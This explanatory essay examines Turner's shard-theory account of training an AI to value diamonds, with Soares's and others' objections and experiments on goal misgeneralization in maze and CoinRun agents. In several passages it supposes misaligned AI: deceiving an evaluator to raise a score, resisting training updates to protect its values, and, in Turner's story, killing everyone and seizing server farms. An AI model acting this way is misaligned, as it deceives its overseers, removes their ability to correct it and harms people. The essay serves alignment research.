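In many alignment proposals, designers first look for a scoring rule that captures what they want (outer alignment) and then build an AI that cares only about getting a high score (inner alignment). For diamonds, the score might be the number of diamonds that a very intelligent person would expect a plan to produce.

Turner objects in *Inner and outer alignment* that this AI would care about the person's estimate rather than diamonds. It would mislead the person if that were an easier way to raise the estimate. He compares the approach to building a superintelligence that cares only about making toasters, then setting up the world so that it can make them only by making diamonds. He is 95 percent confident that scoring rules for real-world tasks will always have flaws of this kind for a superintelligence to exploit.

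Turner therefore diagnoses Yudkowsky's test problems differently. Researchers have failed to find a safe scoring rule for human values, for diamonds and for a strawberry on a plate. Turner agrees that the complexity of the goal can't explain all three failures, but he blames the demand for a scoring rule that no superintelligence can fool. He concludes that these failures are weak evidence of how difficult alignment would be by other methods.

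In Turner's account, reward shapes the network as a chisel shapes a statue, and it doesn't have to describe the finished agent. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. The rewards only have to suit the situations the robot meets in training, not every plan a superintelligence might think of. Turner's trainers score at most 1,000 early trials, while an agent with ten options at each of 20 steps already has 10²⁰ possible plans.

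A commenter under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* questioned whether Turner had escaped the problem, since his trainers' rewards would also contain errors, which optimization tends to find. Turner replied that a robot learning from its own attempts doesn't search all possible behaviours for the one that earns the most reward, so training can strengthen an exploit only after the robot has tried it. In his discussion with Wentworth, he granted that trainers may need considerable skill in rewarding behaviour in the situations that do arise.

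Turner is probably right that this is much easier than scoring every imaginable plan. But the robot gets better at finding exploits as it becomes more capable, so the trainers' rewards have to create the right shard before that happens. He thinks rewards hardly matter after a certain point, because an extremely capable AI could set its own learning rate to zero and stop further training from changing it. If the early training had gone wrong, the trainers could no longer correct it.

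### Would the agent fool its own concept?

Without the outside evaluator, the agent still has its own concept of diamond. If it prefers plans that activate this concept strongly, it might look for an input that activates the concept more than any real diamond could, such as a strange pattern that the network registers as extremely diamond-like.

Turner answers by asking why people don't do this with friendship. He imagines a plan to find an input that would trick his future self into giving "hanging out with my friends" a top rating. He predicts that this would leave him daydreaming alone. He judges the plan by his present desire to see his friends, so he rejects it and never begins the search. A diamond-valuing agent that considered deceiving itself would likewise predict that the plan led to few diamonds. Turner adds that an agent can't consider searching for such inputs unless it can think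 about its own thinking, and by then it can also see why the search would be a bad idea.

This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate self-deception. The agent uses its present values to judge the consequences its world model predicts, and the model predicts an agent staring at a pattern, with no diamonds. But the answer depends on an accurate prediction. If the agent mistakes some new material for diamond, it will predict many diamonds and see nothing wrong with the plan. Turner concedes that the optimizer's curse may lead agents to fool themselves by accident to some extent, but he doesn't expect the effect to be strong.

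Another reader asked how fooling oneself differs from thinking long and hard. An agent that considered every possible plan would eventually find some that appealed to it for bad reasons, even without looking for them. Turner was confident that the two could be distinguished. He clarified that he was claiming only that intelligent agents want to avoid such plans, not that they never fall for them. How well they succeed probably depends on how widely they search and how well they can predict their own mistakes.

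People sometimes fail to protect what they value. *Inner and outer alignment* includes the case of an American woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the current also gave her erotic pleasure, and over the next two years she neglected her husband and children to stimulate herself, sometimes for whole days. Turner uses the case to show that it would be a disaster if people cared only about activating their reward circuits. It also shows that someone can abandon what she cared about without planning to deceive herself. Turner reports a milder version from his own life, in which he thought that opening a web page would change his values in a way he wouldn't endorse, but the thought only sometimes stopped him.

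### Keeping the concept in use

The robot goes on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. Trainers also offer it gambles. For example, they reward it for choosing a 50 percent chance of five diamonds over two guaranteed diamonds, so that it learns to pursue a higher average number. Meanwhile, self-supervised learning continues and the world model grows. A more capable network might find an unfamiliar concept that predicts the world better than "diamond", and the agent might begin to act on that concept instead.

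Turner expects repeated reward to prevent this. The diamond shard helps the robot get the reward, so each update strengthens the shard and the concept it uses. A rival concept is unlikely to gain influence, because the robot already does what earns the reward. Researchers call this gradient starvation. In the formula for the simple robot, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the robot approaches a diamond half the time and about 0.01 when it approaches 99 percent of the time. A rival concept that appears at that later stage therefore receives about one twenty-fifth of the reinforcement that the diamond concept did at the start.

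The protection is weaker when the task is new. A robot that succeeds in half of its first mazes has plenty left to learn, so other rules can gain strength quickly. One reader asked how the agent would stay motivated by diamonds while it learned tasks that have little to do with them. A specialized maze-solving shard might plan better than the diamond shard, take over in mazes and receive most of the credit for the reward. If this happened in enough tasks, the diamond shard could lose most of its influence. Turner replied that it was a question of degree, and that people who take up a new activity don't usually lose their other important values. He wants an agent with several values, so he can allow some maze-solving shards unrelated to diamonds, but he still needs the diamond shard to stay influential in the agent's largest plans.

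His argument also relies on path dependence, meaning that what a network learns first affects what it learns later. The commenter who raised the problem of reward errors doubted that this effect would be strong in very large networks. Each weight has to change less in a larger network, so the order in which it learns things may matter less. Each update also strengthens everything that contributed to a good result, which could make the network keep many hypotheses instead of building on the first successful one. The commenter noted that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect, but thought it almost too good to be true that path dependence would provide exactly what alignment needs. Turner answered that this was no reason for it to fail.

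The evidence gives Turner's assumption limited support. *Let's Agree to Agree*, which he cites, found that networks with different architectures learn the examples in common datasets in a similar order. This makes it more plausible that small models can reveal what larger ones will learn early, but it doesn't show that early lessons last. The cheese-preference experiment by Li and colleagues is more relevant, because two models with different earlier training learned different goals from identical conversations. But it didn't involve a long series of rewards or a growing world model, so it doesn't test the most important part of Turner's argument.

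Continued reward may also help when an AI finds a better way to represent crystals and its goal no longer picks out diamonds. If the network replaces its old concept of diamond during training, the next reward for reaching a diamond will strengthen whatever is active at the time, including the new concept. Training would then roughly perform utility rebinding, without the formula that Arbital couldn't provide. But this works only while trainers keep supplying real diamonds and rewards, and the agent lets the updates change it.

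Later in the story, the agent comes to understand its own training and avoids updates it predicts would make it care less about diamonds. It then kills everyone, takes over the world's server farms, and combines its shards into a stable utility function in which diamonds have the most weight. Turner leaves open whether a desire to be "near" diamonds would still work once the agent realized it was a program spread across a server farm rather than a robot.

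## Whether the shard-theory route answers the original problem

Soares answered Turner in the same month, October 2022. He praised the proposal for being concrete, but summed it up as training an AI around diamonds and hoping that some of its interest in them would survive as it became far more capable. He made four objections, and Turner replied to each. They disagree partly about what training would do and partly about which problem they are trying to solve.

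### Would training on diamonds produce a general intelligence?

Soares first objected that Turner's training would produce only "an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds", since a robot can walk up to a diamond without much thought. If the trainers added tasks that did require thought, Soares expected the new rewards to promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

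Turner pointed out that his curriculum already includes chess and difficult mazes. Trainers can take any task with a clear end and plenty of room for improvement, let the AI play against itself where that helps, and put a diamond at the end. He also argued that an AI that has copied many human skills might surpass its teachers by learning when to use each skill. Simple statistical formulas often predict better than human experts for a similar reason, because experts know which facts matter, such as a patient's weight, but are bad at deciding how much each should count. Turner admitted that the AI would need a great deal of experience to learn this. His reply is still a fair answer to the objection that diamonds can't teach an AI to think, since a robot would have to think to win a chess game that leads to a diamond.

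The rest of the objection is an empirical disagreement. Turner agreed that the agent would also acquire goals unrelated to diamonds. He expected the diamond shard to gain the most overall because every reward comes with a diamond, while skill at mazes helps only in mazes. But a habit of finding out how things work also helps with every task. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and each success strengthens the diamond shard by 0.2, a specialized skill by 0.5 and general curiosity by 0.3. After one success at each kind of task, the diamond shard has gained 20, each specialized skill 0.5 and curiosity 30. Turner's argument is a reason to expect the diamond shard to become stronger than skill at mazes, but not stronger than curiosity. Neither he nor Soares had evidence about how much training would strengthen each one.

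An experiment with a simple game shows that a useful means can become a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Both Soares and Turner would have predicted something like this. The agent also kept opening chests, so it had gained a new goal without losing the intended one.

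### Glitter, cut stones and nearness

Even if some interest in diamonds formed, Soares expected it to break up into interests in glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, and being near diamonds rather than having diamonds exist. Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to". Turner conceded that getting the diamond shard to form properly was hard, and said this was one of the main ways he expected his story to fail. But he thought fairly simple interventions might be enough, and considered the problem a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

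Researchers can test this with small agents, and some had already done so. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

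Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new ones. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make agents go to coins anywhere.

These results support Turner's plan to show the robot sapphires and chairs as well as diamonds, because a few cases where two rules give different answers can make a large difference. But the experimenters knew which two rules they had to tell apart. Turner's trainers would have to think of glitter, cut, nearness and anything else that usually accompanies a diamond.

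A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the worry about glitter. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference came from the network's own tendencies. An agent rewarded for approaching diamonds could similarly choose a brilliant piece of glass over a rough diamond.

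There is also slight evidence for "in addition to". Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would bump into it by accident. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would, so it may have had a weak interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a 3.63 percent advantage for its own standard agent, but suggests that the agent may simply have been good at avoiding monsters and lava.

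The same work presents a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After the usual training, the agent continued to learn in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any information about rewards in those levels, and reportedly learned to pursue the coin. This is encouraging for cases where trainers can show an agent the new situations in advance, but they can't do that for situations it will encounter only after becoming much more capable than it was in training.

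Soares was therefore right that agents readily pick up correlates, and Turner was right that modest changes to training can prevent this, at least in games. The 2026 language-model experiments complicate both points. Li and colleagues used explanatory documents, which Turner's robot trainers did not have, and Liu and colleagues found that training on one value also shifted others.

### A network that wanted cheese and a corner

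Turner later supervised a study of the internals of one of these agents, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The agent was a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

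They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two, and tried to predict its choice from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese", so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length. Shard theory predicts this kind of pattern, in which a goal becomes active when its object is in view.

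The researchers next looked for a representation of the cheese in the network's internal activity. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Viewing these grids as images, the researchers found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. To check that these channels mattered, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the different maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not only, through the information they carried about the cheese's position.

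Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network past the real cheese toward a location the researchers had chosen. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder. They measured their control by the network's typical probability of taking the correct next step toward a target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the chance of walking ten steps without a detour is about 1.3 percent and 2.6 percent, respectively. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found.

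Subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze also weakened its pursuit of cheese, but adding that difference did not strengthen it. This is probably a reason for caution about trying to turn an agent into a maximizer by finding its concept of diamond and amplifying it.

This study is good evidence for part of Turner's account. Training had connected a learned concept to behaviour, and researchers could find and redirect the connection without writing a definition of cheese. The study is also an example of what Soares feared, because the network was rewarded only for reaching cheese but learned to pursue the corner too. It provides little evidence about concepts that change. The researchers recognized the cheese channels by comparing them with a picture of the maze, and the network never learned anything that changed its concept of cheese.

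### Would reflection settle on diamonds?

Soares expected the worst trouble to come once the AI was smart enough to examine its own values. Many human values are active only in some situations. A person who could never kill 100,000 people one by one might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, that person might decide to care more about people out of sight, or less about people in front of them. Soares argued that the values a mind ends up with depend heavily on how it resolves such conflicts.

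He added that the strongest feeling doesn't always prevail. People may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. By the same reasoning, a diamond shard could dominate an agent's behaviour in training and still be overruled when the agent reflected.

Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result will judge changes to its own values the same way. It would reject a change that removed its interest in diamonds, because it predicts that its future self would then make fewer of them. He also thought that the enjoyment of mockery loses because it directly opposes other values, such as kindness. Diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, and an agent that wanted both could use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

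This is a good argument if the diamond shard already controls the agent's decisions when reflection begins and the agent can tell which changes would weaken the shard. Turner's essay gives reasons to think that a software agent would be better than people at spotting such changes. The agent could test an update on a copy of itself, watch for changes in the copy's values and restore an earlier version if something went wrong. But Turner noted in a comment that some changes would be hard to spot, such as one that made the agent lose interest in diamonds only after it saw a red object.

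Small losses could also accumulate. In a related discussion, one participant imagined an AI that keeps 95 percent of its goals through each round of self-improvement. After 100 rounds, it would have about 0.6 percent of them left. To end up with half, which would satisfy Turner, it would need to keep about 99.3 percent in each round.

Soares predicted that the agent would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond, even if it had formed a diamond shard. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't oppose such a plan. Soares's examples do not answer this. They show that the result of reflection is hard to foresee, which is a reason to doubt Turner's story but not to expect the agent to give up diamonds in particular.

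Another reader suggested a possible reason, which is that a reflective agent keeps only the few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking, instead of adding up all its shards by strength. This would favour curiosity or power over diamonds. The reader compared the weaker shards to an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would turn into a moral principle. Someone else proposed training the agent during reflection too, by rewarding it whenever it concluded that it wanted more diamonds. By then, however, the agent might understand its training well enough to state that conclusion without meaning it.

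Readers also argued over whether people keep their evolved goals as they become more capable. Birth rates fall as education and income rise, and in many countries they are too low to maintain the population. But some people who are entirely free to choose otherwise still have many children. The evidence suggests that more power weakens a goal in many minds without removing it from all of them, but it can't show which kind of mind a particular training run would produce.

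Both sides mostly make assertions on this point. One reader observed that shard theory starts with reflexes and ends with something like rational agents bargaining inside one head, with little about the steps in between. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, and elsewhere said he would like to see a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

### What "near a diamond" means to a server farm

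An agent that keeps its diamond shard still has to know what the shard refers to, so the ontology identification problem remains. Turner listed this problem among his open questions as "catastrophic ontological shift" and gave the example of a robot that learns it is running on a server farm.

Wentworth had raised a related point about the early training. He thought that approaching a diamond requires more than a concept of diamond, because the agent also needs some concept of itself or of the body it controls. Turner thought a representation of the nearby space would be enough. That is plausible for a robot with one camera, but it leaves "nearby" undefined for an agent with thousands of cameras or none. In training, several possible meanings would have led to the same behaviour:

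| Possible meaning of "near me" | What the agent might do later |
|---|---|
| Near the robot it controlled in training | Pile diamonds around one old machine |
| Near any camera it controls | Put a camera beside every diamond |
| Near the computers it runs on | Ship diamonds to data centres |
| Nothing, because a program has no location | Lose interest in nearness |

None of these requires the agent to make any new diamonds. In Turner's story, the strongest part of the diamond shard concerns acquiring diamonds, but that raises the same question, because the agent has to know what counts as having something. A desire to produce diamonds avoids the question because it doesn't refer to the agent. This is another reason to accept Wentworth's suggestion and reward the robot for increasing the number of diamonds.

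Turner expected that more thought would solve the problem. A reader who liked the essay considered the problem one of the two hardest on his list, along with keeping the other shards from removing the diamond shard.

The same reader also worried about the agent's concept of diamond. Turner had argued that continued rewards would keep the agent using its familiar concept while its world model grew. The reader thought the agent's own wish to preserve that concept might be the only thing stopping a drift toward "more and more alien-yet-effective abstractions", and Turner agreed that this was possible. If so, nothing would protect the concept between early training and the time when the agent understood itself well enough to protect it, and its world model might change a great deal in between.

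A more optimistic commenter argued that an AI containing a language model could easily find diamond in a new ontology. The language model encodes how diamond relates to carbon, jewellery, cutting tools and many other things, and the commenter thought that only one mapping into another world model would fit all those relations well. Physicists can similarly find Newton's laws inside relativistic quantum theory, as the limit for large, slow objects.

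This works better for "diamond" than for "near me", because a library of human writing contains many facts about diamonds and few about what nearness means for a distributed program. The commenter also acknowledged that a correct mapping would not make the AI pursue diamonds, and that training might instead produce an AI that pursued a biased estimate of them. Shard theory was supposed to deal with this by using reward to connect the concept to action, but that connection forms early, when the concept is simple, and has to hold after the concept has been translated.

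### Choices the story leaves open

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, an essay from early 2023, makes a different criticism. It argues that the approach depends on choices nobody knows how to make, and that it sounds easier than it is because Turner's diamond story leaves them out. The essay is about using methods like those in that story to train an AI on human values, but most of its points also apply to diamonds.

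One of these choices is the order and difficulty of the tasks. If the tasks are too simple, the agent can succeed with rules that don't involve the intended concept. If they become hard too quickly, the agent may settle for rules that are merely better than nothing. In the discussion, the essay's author compared this second problem to learning chess by repeatedly playing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, with a reward for each captured piece. The learner would become good at capturing pieces but never learn to win a game.

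The timing of reflection is another problem. An agent that begins to protect its values too early will lock in crude ones, perhaps "approach shiny things", while one that begins too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Turner's story depends on the diamond shard being strong before the agent can defend its values, but Turner does not give trainers a way to arrange this.

Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself, and that it wasn't obvious that only a narrow range of choices would work. Values might form so reliably that most sensible choices would succeed. The critic asked how anyone would learn that this was so. Turner said that whether the approach would work was a separate question from whether people could know so in advance, and that he was claiming only that the approach might work.

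The distinction is fair, but drawing it concedes a lot. If trainers have to make ten independent choices and have an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, they have about an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right. If nearly any choice works, the chance is close to 100 percent. Nobody knew which case was closer to the truth, and a developer would want to know before training an agent that could take over the world.

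One supporter thought the criticism was too pessimistic, since developers could correct many of their choices as they went along. The critic also expected progress on the curriculum, because researchers can vary the tasks in Atari games and see how the trained agents generalize. To the critic, controlling the timing of reflection seemed much harder and might require a different approach altogether.

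### Two different problems

Soares's last objection was that Turner had answered the wrong question, since MIRI had asked for an AI that *definitely* optimizes one chosen thing. He granted that building an AI that probably makes a decent amount of diamond, but also spends resources on many other things, would be some progress. But he thought it would fall short of the general understanding of how to aim minds that MIRI wanted.

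Turner agreed that he had not solved that problem, and said he had never claimed to. He thought MIRI had been wrong to choose it, partly because of his dispute with Soares over unlimited computing power. He considered a plausible way of getting lots of diamonds to be progress in itself, given how little anyone knew about directing an AI toward things in the real world. He was content to disagree about how much credit it deserved.

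Turner and Yudkowsky disagree about what the problem is, and no experiment could settle that. If Turner's method worked as he described, Yudkowsky's question would remain unanswered, because the agent would still want power and games, and its makers could not have said beforehand how much it would want each. If every attempt to write a diamond maximizer failed, that would not show that Turner's method fails.

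The gap could narrow if researchers learned to predict which goals a given series of rewards would produce. A commenter proposed training a million AIs with different reward schemes, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, and repeating the process with bananas and chairs. Researchers who could do this reliably would know something general about how to direct a mind toward a chosen goal, which is what Soares wanted. The commenter acknowledged that the AIs that seemed best might only be better at deceiving the researchers, so the plan would need dependable ways of looking inside them.

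### Later positions

Turner originally wrote that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the scenes in which the robot should approach. After Wentworth's criticism, Turner dropped the word "perfectly", which he said his argument did not need. Some time after the maze study of 2023, he explained that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material on shard theory and had decided to look for experimental results instead. This changed his method but did not retract the theory, since he regarded the maze network as evidence that real systems develop several goals tied to situations.

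Soares has not come closer to his view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky still argue, again by comparison with evolution, that developers do not get the goals they train for.

In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, other researchers reconsidered the theory now that language models write out their reasoning before they answer. One participant thought it described these models fairly well, because they don't appear to maximize any single thing and don't usually treat reward as their goal. But the participant expected both to change as models became more intelligent and reflective, and thought the theory would be a useful guide only until then. The person who started the discussion was unsure whether the theory claims to apply after that point, since one of its theses is that the more agentic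 shards will seize power.
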